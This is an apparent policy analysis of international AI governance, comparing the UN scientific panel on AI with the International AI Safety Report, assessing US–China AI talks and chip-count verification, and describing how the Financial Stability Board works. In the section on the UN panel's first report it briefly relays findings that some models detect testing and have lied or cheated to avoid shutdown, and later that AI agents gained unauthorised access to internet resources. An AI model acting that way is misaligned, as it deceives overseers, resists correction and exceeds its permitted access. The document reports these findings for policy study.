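The lack of a treaty behind the UN's AI panel may matter less than it seems, because the IPCC also began without one, and its early work helped bring one about. But the scientists and policymakers who called for the IPCC at a conference in Toronto in 1988 called for a global convention at the same time. The governments that created the UN's AI panel asked for a panel and a dialogue, and the only further step they have committed to is holding consultations on "common understandings" about priorities.

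Even with a treaty, the climate record is discouraging. Annual greenhouse gas emissions rose from the equivalent of about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide when the IPCC was founded to almost 55 billion tonnes in 2022. Emissions might have risen faster without the IPCC, but the climate case suggests that policymakers can agree on the facts for decades and still do too little. Liverman and Sokona draw a similar lesson for AI and worry that a new body might underestimate risks and distract from action.

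### Earlier proposals and the route to the UN

In December 2018, before Bremmer and Suleyman made their proposal, the governments of Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence and compared it to the IPCC. It started work in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with 15 founding members, including the United States and the EU but not China. Its expert groups mostly ran projects on topics such as data governance and the future of work, and governments never came to rely on it for an agreed account of what AI could do. In 2024 it merged its work with the OECD's.

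In October 2023, two months after the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Suleyman and others, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. The expert-led body would tell governments what AI systems could currently do and what was likely to come next. Its name narrowed the subject to safety, whereas the essay's panel would have assessed AI's effects in general. They timed the proposal for the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain was about to host at Bletchley Park.

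The same month, Guterres appointed his High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members included Bremmer and, in a personal capacity, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. The body's interim report, in December 2023, adapted Bremmer and Suleyman's term, suggesting that a "techno-prudential" model, similar to the macroprudential approach in central banking, might help protect global stability from AI's risks. Since Bremmer helped write the report, this is weak evidence that others had adopted the idea.

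The final report of September 2024 recommended a scientific panel whose members would serve in a personal capacity. They would write an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, with shorter publications in between. The final report did not recommend an international AI agency at that stage, so the panel was the most concrete new institution it proposed. Later that month, UN members committed to creating the panel when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

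They then had to decide how closely to follow the IPCC. The Carnegie Endowment had suggested that the UN do what it does best, producing reports with deep involvement from member states, while other groups did the work that needed speed or inside knowledge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council would aim for consensus on each report, but could approve it by a two-thirds majority and add notes of dissent. This would have kept some government commitment and removed the single-country veto.

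The negotiators chose neither. They could not agree on detailed principles for how the panel should work, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own procedures. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, and says they wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative guidance, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. These positions were roughly the reverse of 1988, when the United States wanted more control over climate scientists. Both groups agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies.

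Bremmer and Suleyman limited the panel to assessment. Their division of labour rests on the idea that keeping assessment apart from regulation protects scientific credibility. The United Nations University (2025) made the same argument in a policy brief on earlier scientific panels.

### Two panels at work

The second body produces the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments at the Bletchley summit backed a report on the state of the science, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Bengio now also co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

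| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, outside the military | Risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them |
| Membership | 40 experts from 37 countries, with three-year terms | About 100 contributors under one chair, including nominees of some 30 governments |
| Role of governments | Appoint the members; do not approve the text | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts; do not approve the text |
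| Role of companies | Four members have their main job at large US technology firms | Company staff are among the outside reviewers |
| Speed | About three months for the first report, then annual | Roughly annual, with shorter updates |
| Output so far | Preliminary report, July 2026 | Interim report, May 2024; full editions, January 2025 and February 2026; two updates in late 2025 |

The UN panel has the stronger claim to represent the world. The Secretary-General ran an open call and recommended 40 people, whom the General Assembly appointed. The Assembly's resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. It also requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

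The UN panel lacks the support of the United States, which has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote in August 2025, but the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members six months later. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Paraguay also voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The panel therefore began work without the full backing of the major AI players, which the 2023 design required.

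The panel can still read American research, and two Americans sit on it, but the vote makes the US government less likely to press companies to share evidence or to accept the panel's findings as common ground in any talks with China. The panel's mandate would limit its usefulness in such talks anyway, because the resolution confines it to non-military matters. The panel has taken this to exclude even the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military domain.

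#### The UN panel's first report

The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its central finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Models now score so high on many standard tests that the tests can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models can detect when someone is testing them, and some have lied or cheated in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down.

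The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who must either act now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence that may come too late. Bremmer and Suleyman made a similar argument for precaution, but the panel does not adopt their conclusion that developers should have to prove their systems safe. Like the IPCC, it has to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

The list of questions the panel cannot yet answer may be the most useful part for governments choosing between policies. The panel found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI but little evidence about whether they work. It could not say whether productivity gains on individual tasks would add up to gains for whole economies, or how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. At the launch, Ressa said that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according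 to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed criticism, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended the panel. They argued that the panel had not shown how it ensures its independence from governments or industry, and that it had played down disagreements among its 40 members. They also thought it gave too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk compared with the everyday harms of existing systems, and that these priorities matched the research interests of its most prominent members.

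The criticism of the panel's independence from governments is partly unfair. Nothing in the resolution lets governments edit or approve the text, and the panel stated that it had full discretion over the content. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government. But governments chose the members, and a UN office with its own policy mandate coordinates the secretariat. Oweke reports that member states had been unwilling to give that office the job. The resolution instead asked the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, and several UN agencies lent staff.

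The criticism is stronger on money and private interests. The panel named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It did not say how much each gave or on what conditions. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep those disclosures up to date, but the report contains none of them. Tucker and colleagues point out that the IPCC also keeps its authors' declarations confidential, though a standing committee reviews them. They want the AI panel to have such a committee, with rules on when members must step aside, and to publish each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does.

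The complaint that the panel smooths over disagreement is partly right. The panel sometimes presents conflicting results together, such as a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect. But it doesn't say where its own members disagreed, and it seldom says how confident it is in a finding. IPCC authors routinely state their confidence, which takes little time.

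Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the panel warns against letting developers assess themselves but relies on evidence from developers and people close to them. One of their examples, the doubling time for software tasks, is not the best choice, because that research comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, rather than from a developer. Their general point holds, because even METR needs companies to cooperate to test a model before release. The panel has no better source, but it could say which of its claims rest on company evidence that nobody outside the company has checked.

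The panel also does not describe any outside review of the report. It presents the report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts after publication, whereas the IPCC would have held two rounds of review first. Consulting afterwards is reasonable for a preliminary report that had to be ready for a meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It would be harder to defend for the first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) has promised for 2027. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, that report has to be ready for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May, so the panel has about ten months to consult, draft and review.

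#### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's other project has had more time to develop its method. An independent team writes the text, and an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations comments on it. Bengio, as chair, has the final say, so no government can block a sentence. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

The writers have also adapted more to the pace of AI than the UN panel has. They concluded that a yearly report was not enough and published two short updates in 2025, one in October on new capabilities and one in November on safeguards and risk management. The second full edition followed in February 2026. The UN panel can do something similar through its thematic briefs, and it plans several, on subjects including child safety, the environment and whether governance instruments work.

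The *International AI Safety Report* can be produced quickly because it covers less, dealing only with general-purpose AI and mainly with its risks. It has no mandate from the General Assembly and no fixed place in any negotiation. The British government pays for it and could stop if it lost interest. Countries that had no part in choosing its authors also have less reason to accept its findings, which is one reason to have a UN panel.

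The two panels are closely connected. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and the UN panel cites the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* for some of its main claims, including the evidence dilemma and the finding that outsiders depend on developers for safety data. The UN panel's agreement on these points is a useful endorsement of the report, but not independent confirmation. The panels are therefore less able to check each other, and such checking was part of the Carnegie Endowment's case for several complementary efforts.

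### How much of the 2023 design exists

Both bodies regularly assess the state of AI and its risks, which was part of the 2023 design. The UN panel is much closer to that design in global standing and its link to international negotiations, because it belongs to the United Nations and reports to a meeting open to every member state. The *International AI Safety Report* is closer in speed and technical detail about the most advanced models.

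The design also called for work on policy options, but neither body does much of this. The UN panel has catalogued governance instruments and discussed ways to improve testing, but it can't yet compare how well different policies work. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews technical safeguards in more depth but makes no recommendations.

Companies have a smaller role in both than the technopolar argument would suggest. UN negotiators mainly wanted to keep companies at a distance, even though companies hold the evidence a panel most needs. As a result, four employees of large technology firms help write the UN report in a personal capacity, but their employers have no duty to give the panel any data. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of industry influence on these terms. Requiring developers to give the panel specified test results would provide the evidence without giving companies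 a say over the conclusions. Only national governments could impose this requirement, and the government of the country with the most leading developers voted against appointing the panel's members.

The UN panel may not have long to change this. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 2027–28 session, before the members' first term ends in February 2029. By then governments will have seen one preliminary report and one full report.

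## The arms-control channel between the United States and China

The second regime in the 2023 proposal is mainly a bargain between the United States and China, so it cannot work without US participation, whereas a scientific panel can, though badly. The two governments first held formal talks on AI in May 2024. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not announced any agreement to count, inspect or cap anything.

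### What the essay asked for

*The AI power paradox* discusses the US–China regime briefly and tentatively. Besides the monitoring of chips and data centres, it suggests guardrails "proposed and policed by a third party", but it does not name a third party, specify what the guardrails would forbid, or explain what would happen to a government that broke them.

Eurasia Group's brief leaves out the third party that polices the two governments in the essay, and makes the two countries' largest technology companies co-founders of the regime. These companies own many of the chips and data centres, so they would be helping to design the inspection of their own property. They have knowledge that inspectors would need, but someone else would have to do the inspecting.

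Both texts look back to the Cold War, but Washington and Moscow checked compliance with their main arms treaties themselves, without a third party. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, each government monitored the other with its own satellites and inspectors. The precedent for outside inspection is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them. The essay combines these two traditions because it aims both to restrain a race between rivals and to keep dangerous systems away from everyone else. The superpowers accepted outside inspection of other countries much more readily than of their own warheads, which is a bad sign for any plan for a third party to police Washington and Beijing.

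### Counting chips

Bremmer and Suleyman called the nuclear comparison out of date but borrowed verification from arms control. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns trained models, which are only files, and the second concerns the hardware used to train them. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips running for weeks or months, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Few companies can make those chips.

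A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That just fits into the combined memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips, which make up a single server. The H200 was the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could license from the United States in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Inspectors could reasonably hope to find a hall with 50,000 chips, but not every eight-chip server, let alone every hard disk with a copy of the model.

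A chip count is poorly suited to slowing the spread of dangerous systems, the goal on which Bremmer and Suleyman thought the two governments were most likely to cooperate. Once a dangerous model exists, it spreads mainly by copying, which a chip count does little to prevent. The count would do more to restrain the companies that train the largest models, but neither government wants to slow the race among them. It would still help against spread by limiting how many others could train such a model themselves.

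A count might work as follows. Chipmakers report each advanced chip they sell, and buyers declare where they have installed it. Inspectors visit the declared data centres, compare serial numbers with the declarations, and use satellite images and electricity records to look for sites that nobody has declared. From the number of chips they can work out the largest training run that a country or company could carry out. Suppose 50,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

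50,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 operations

This is about 17 times the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (10^25 operations of training computation).

The same sum shows roughly how accurate the count would have to be. If a country declared a million chips and inspectors could confirm the total only to within 5%, the 50,000 chips in doubt would be enough for that training run. Arms-control inspectors need to catch only the violations large enough to matter, and to catch them early enough for the other side to respond. A few hidden missiles among thousands would not have changed the nuclear balance. The effect of one hidden training run on the balance in AI is harder to judge, because nobody knows in advance how much more capable the resulting model will be.

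Even a perfect count of the chips would not show what they are being used for. The same data centre can be used to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. Inspectors would need records of the work to tell which, and companies treat these records as trade secrets, while armed forces consider them even more sensitive. According to Baker's 2023 study, workable verification depends on developing methods in advance, which matters most for these records. No government will let a rival read the logs of its military data centres, so someone would have to develop a way to check the logs without revealing their contents.

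Counting chips by country also misses remote use. Chinese companies have been able to rent computing power in data centres abroad, where an inspector in China would not see it. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 16 November 2026. American sales records also omit chips made in China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese firms were ordering few H200s because China was building up its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. As that industry grows, the sales records will cover a smaller share of China's chips, and a reliable count will depend more on Beijing's consent.

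A fixed cap on training computation would also weaken over time. Estimates cited by Ho and colleagues suggest that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years. At that rate, a cap of 10^26 operations would after four years permit a model that would have needed 10^28 at the start. To keep the limit equally strict, the two governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and renegotiate each time.

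Some monitoring of chips may begin without China's agreement. In December 2026, members of Congress planned to add proposals to the annual defence bill for tracking chips licensed for sale to China and closing loopholes in cloud access, according to UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress*. Nobody would track American chips in return. Such one-sided tracking makes it harder to persuade Beijing to accept a mutual regime, since a list of China's chips would be just as useful for enforcing export controls as for verifying a treaty. However, a treaty could give China a look inside American data centres, which one-sided tracking cannot.

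### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first formal talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Chinese account, which 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай* relayed from China Radio, the two sides exchanged views on technological risks and global governance, and Beijing objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. The account lists no commitments.

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first limit on AI that the two countries' leaders had jointly accepted, although it covered only one decision, which neither government had shown any sign of delegating to AI.

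The next step came in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the delegations. The Geneva meeting had also been called the first, so this was more a restart than a continuation.

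Xi was in Washington that week for a summit with President Trump. On 25 September the White House announced a bilateral communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. China's State Council published almost the same terms a day later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The most visible difference is that the Chinese text uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the talks are about hypothetical future machines. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

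The leaders set modest expectations. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

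Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He gave two different standards in the same sentence, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A small drone strike without human approval would break the first standard but might satisfy the second. He also did not explain what counts as involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack.

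No written statement released after the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but it did not mention limits on military systems. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The evidence for a military understanding therefore comes mainly from American officials describing a conversation.

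The leaders' meeting was separate from the exchange that the September agreement had promised for November. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese group that publishes the United Daily News, reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能對話，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the exchange as forthcoming. It is unclear whether it took place, and no result from it is known.

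### How the talks compare with the proposal

The agenda is close to what Bremmer and Suleyman predicted. They thought that the spread of dangerous systems and the threat of AI copying itself beyond anyone's control could bring the two governments together. According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, Bessent has said that future discussions could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

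The institutions are much further away. There is no third party, and the two governments would struggle to agree on one. Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, while Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A UN inspectorate would be the obvious candidate, but Trump's language seems meant to rule out that kind of body.

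The talks have also produced no system of verification. The closest thing to a limit is the promise of human control, which would be hard to check even if the two governments wrote it down. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may differ from one that does not only in a software setting, which its operator could change as soon as the inspectors left. The November 2024 statement has the same weakness because it is also a promise about how armed forces will behave, and such promises are harder to check than a stock of chips.

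Companies have no announced role in the channel, so neither the essay's idea of companies as signatories nor the brief's idea of companies as co-founders has been tried here. But Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, an official at one end of the channel might know no more about an incident than the official at the other.

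The two sides would then have to decide what deserves a warning. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done elsewhere that summer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The lower threshold would give earlier warning and produce many more alerts, but governments would have to admit many more embarrassing failures. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

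An alert also has to be believable. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory break into a Chinese power company, and Washington calls to say it was an accident. A government that had planned the attack would make the same call. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, supports a hotline but finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The caller could make the message more credible by sharing the agents' logs and helping to shut the agents down. But those logs might reveal how the model works or which defences it got past. Triolo expected the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect such information.

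The channel arguably fits Bremmer and Suleyman's third regime, which deals with crises, better than their second, because it starts working only after something has gone wrong.

### Whether to start with talks

Supporters of this route can fairly say that nothing stronger is available. Chan considered an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits now. He still saw value in talks that help both governments understand the risks.

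The history of the Cold War offers some support. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other of unexplained nuclear incidents. They did not agree to on-site inspection of missiles until the treaty of 1987. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology argue that the United States and China should start talking regularly before an AI crisis occurs (*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026).

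Talks could also help prepare for verification. Two governments cannot limit dangerous models if they disagree on which models are dangerous. An article by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed shared categories and grades of risk first among possible subjects for November. It also proposed rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen to a side that failed to report them. Setting consequences would take the channel beyond an exchange of views, and notably the suggestion came from the Chinese side. Exchanging test methods, as Bessent proposed, would help the two governments agree on categories and grades of risk, provided that each side shares methods it relies on.

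The opposing case is that the race has not slowed while the diplomats talk. Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", which is almost exactly the winner-takes-all attitude that Bremmer and Suleyman described in 2023.

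A hotline does not slow the building of weapons. The Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years after the Cold War hotline opened. A hotline can prevent a war that starts by mistake, and that alone would justify having one. But if AI systems keep improving at close to their recent pace, the United States and China will not have the 24 years that passed between the Cold War hotline and the first inspections.

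The talks are also vulnerable to disputes elsewhere in the US–China relationship. They take place within the trade consultations, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chan thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to allow the discussions. If so, he may become less willing as China catches up, which is when a limit on both countries would be most valuable. Triolo was more hopeful that an incident channel could stay useful when tensions rise.

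In his Caixin commentary, Abiri proposed that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This could be a next step that goes further than an exchange of views but stops short of inspecting data centres. Each government could impose such requirements on its own companies without admitting foreign inspectors, and even a modest delay for testing would slow the race a little. But without some form of verification, each would have to trust the other to enforce the rules against its own most valuable companies.

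## How the Financial Stability Board works

Governments already regulate the world's largest banks in roughly this way. They agree on common standards through the Financial Stability Board (FSB), each government applies the standards to its own banks, and officials from other countries review how well it has done so. The FSB cannot order a bank to do anything, so its record shows how well governments keep such promises when nobody can force them to.

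### From forum to board

The FSB began as the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 set up after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. G7 finance ministers and central bank governors had asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of Germany's Bundesbank, how the world's financial supervisors and institutions could work together better. He proposed a forum where these bodies would meet. According to the FSB's own history, the G7 endorsed the plan in Bonn in February 1999, and the Forum first met in Washington that April.

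After the 2008 crash, the G20 wanted a stronger body with more members. It replaced the Forum with the FSB in April 2009, and G20 leaders endorsed the FSB's charter in Pittsburgh on 25 September. At the Cannes summit in 2011, G20 leaders called for the FSB to have a firmer organisational footing, which led to an amended charter in 2012 and to the FSB becoming a non-profit association under Swiss law in January 2013. Christina Parajon Skinner, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, mistakenly dates the Forum's replacement to the Cannes summit in her chapter on financial bodies in Microsoft's 2024 volume.

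### Members, committees and legal status

Most countries do not belong to the FSB. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Financial and economic institutions* lists the G20 members, including the European Union, plus Spain, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong. They take part through their finance ministries, central banks and supervisors. The FSB's members also include the IMF, the World Bank, the OECD and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on how much capital banks should hold.

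Other countries can comment through regional consultative groups but have no say in the final decision. The United Nations University's *From Crisis Response to Global Financial Coordination* (2026) reports that Daniel Bradlow, a scholar of international financial institutions, suggests that the G20 copy these groups.

The main decision-making body is the Plenary, where senior officials from all the members decide by consensus. Its chair, currently Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, serves for three years. A steering committee pursues the Plenary's agenda between meetings, and standing committees do most of the detailed work. For example, one looks for weaknesses in the financial system, and another monitors whether members have carried out agreed reforms.

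A small secretariat in Basel supports the committees. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which 63 central banks own, houses the secretariat, formally employs its staff and also hosts the Basel Committee. Skinner suggests that these ties to the BIS may be why the FSB has concentrated on central banks' concerns, even though it nominally answers to the G20.

Under Article 23 of its charter, the FSB creates no legal rights or obligations. Financial officials set it up by agreeing among themselves, without a vote in any national parliament, whereas the IMF and the World Bank were founded by treaty. The FSB's standards are therefore soft law, which binds no one until national authorities put it into law.

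Members still have reasons to comply. If one country regulates its banks strictly and another does not, risky business can move to the second, which regulators call regulatory arbitrage. Each member therefore wants the others to keep their promises, and has to keep its own to persuade them. Skinner adds that officials who already know and trust one another can cooperate more easily in a crisis.

### From a weakness to a national rule

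The FSB's work on banks that are "too big to fail" went through every stage, from finding a weakness to checking national rules. In 2008, governments spent large sums of public money to rescue big banks because they feared what would happen if the banks closed. But a bank that expects to be rescued has less reason to avoid risks, and its lenders have less reason to worry about them.

In this case the crisis itself exposed the weakness. In calmer times, the FSB pools what national authorities see in their own markets to find weaknesses before they do damage. In the August 2026 *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, for instance, Bailey (2026) warned of a disorderly fall in markets and of risks from frontier AI.

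The next stage was to agree on a standard. In September 2009, the G20 asked the FSB for ways to deal with failing financial groups with less disruption. The FSB published a set of measures in November 2011, which the G20 endorsed at Cannes. They included the powers that every country should give the authority in charge of failing banks. These powers should allow the authority to wind up a large bank while keeping its essential services running, and to make shareholders and creditors, rather than taxpayers, bear the losses.

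For this to work, a failing bank must have enough shareholders' money and suitable debt to absorb the losses. In 2015 the FSB added a standard for this called total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), which requires the largest banks to issue bonds that the authorities can write down or turn into shares when a bank fails. The phase-in began on 1 January 2019, more than nine years after the G20's original request.

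National authorities must then write the standards into their own rules. In the United States, as Skinner explains, regulators must draft a rule suited to American law, invite public comments and publish a final version. They can depart from the international text and revise their rules later. The Federal Reserve sets its own capital surcharge for the largest American banks, and in March 2026 it proposed recalibrating the surcharge. Together with other recent and planned changes, the proposals American regulators made that month would reduce the largest banks' required core capital by about $42 billion, or 4.8%, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026).

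The last stage is peer review, which is a condition of membership. A country review examines one member's financial rules and supervision, often to follow up on IMF and World Bank recommendations. A thematic review compares the way many members have handled the same subject. The FSB publishes the results, and members that do badly face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

One of these thematic reviews covered the money a failing bank needs to keep operating while the authorities restructure it. Even a bank with enough capital to cover its losses can run out of cash in days if its depositors panic. The FSB found that fewer than half of the jurisdictions it reviewed had emergency funding arrangements that were clearly defined, large enough and quick to use, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding* in October 2026. Its advice, which is also non-binding,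 was that governments should decide in advance what public money they could lend and how they would recover any losses.

The review followed the collapse of Credit Suisse in March 2023. Credit Suisse was on the FSB's list of the world's most important banks, so it had to meet standards designed to let such a bank fail safely. When it ran short of cash, the Swiss government arranged for its rival UBS to take it over, with emergency loans and a government guarantee. The authorities also wrote off some of Credit Suisse's bonds, so investors bore part of the cost. But Switzerland did not use the procedure that the FSB's members had spent more than a decade preparing for such a bank, and the takeover left the country with an even larger bank.

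FSB members have made less progress on crypto-assets, where no worldwide financial crisis pushed them to act. The FSB published a framework of recommendations in 2023. In 2025 it reviewed 37 jurisdictions, including some non-members, and found that many had yet to act, according to CoinGeek's *FSB annual report warns gaps in 'crypto' regulation*. The European Union had a full licensing regime by then, while Britain and the United States were still working on parts of theirs. The FSB warned in *Implementation Monitoring*, a digest of its publications, that this unevenness creates opportunities for regulatory arbitrage.

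### How a bank gets onto the list

Each November the FSB publishes a list of "global systemically important banks". It draws up the list with national authorities and the Basel Committee, which designed the scoring method.

The method scores each bank in five equally weighted categories: its size, its connections with other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, the complexity of its business, and its activity across borders. A bank's score in each category is its share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. The five categories use 13 measurements in all, and most combine several.

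Suppose a bank has shares of 3%, 2%, 4%, 2% and 3%:

(3% + 2% + 4% + 2% + 3%) ÷ 5 = 2.8%, or 280 basis points

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. A score of 280 puts the bank in the second of five bands, which requires extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Regulators weight assets by risk, so a risky loan counts for more than a safe government bond. If the bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it needs an extra $15 billion of its owners' money to absorb losses. The bank would reach the next band if its five shares added up to at least 16.5%, compared with 14% now. The extra requirement would then rise to $20 billion.

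The FSB published the latest list on 25 November 2026. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, names all 29 banks and gives the extra capital for each band. The score ranges come from the Basel Committee's rules.

| Extra capital | Score in basis points | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 530–629 | None |
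| 2.5% | 430–529 | JPMorgan Chase |
| 2.0% | 330–429 | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 1.5% | 230–329 | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1.0% | 130–229 | Bank of Communications, Bank of New York Mellon, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto-Dominion, Wells Fargo |

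Regulators try to keep the top band empty so that any bank that might grow into it faces a large jump in its capital requirement. Gandel (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* that the banks on the list have not changed since 2023, when Credit Suisse and the Italian bank UniCredit left and Bank of Communications joined. The only banks to change bands this year were BNP Paribas, which went up to 2%, and Japan's MUFG, which went down to 1%.

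Santander is an example of how the list becomes a legal requirement. The Spanish bank scored 208 points overall on data from the end of 2025, according to OKdiario's *Banco Santander gana más peso en la banca mundial* (2026). A bank needs 130 to be on the list. Santander scored 493 for cross-border business but averaged only about 137 across the other four categories, just above the threshold.

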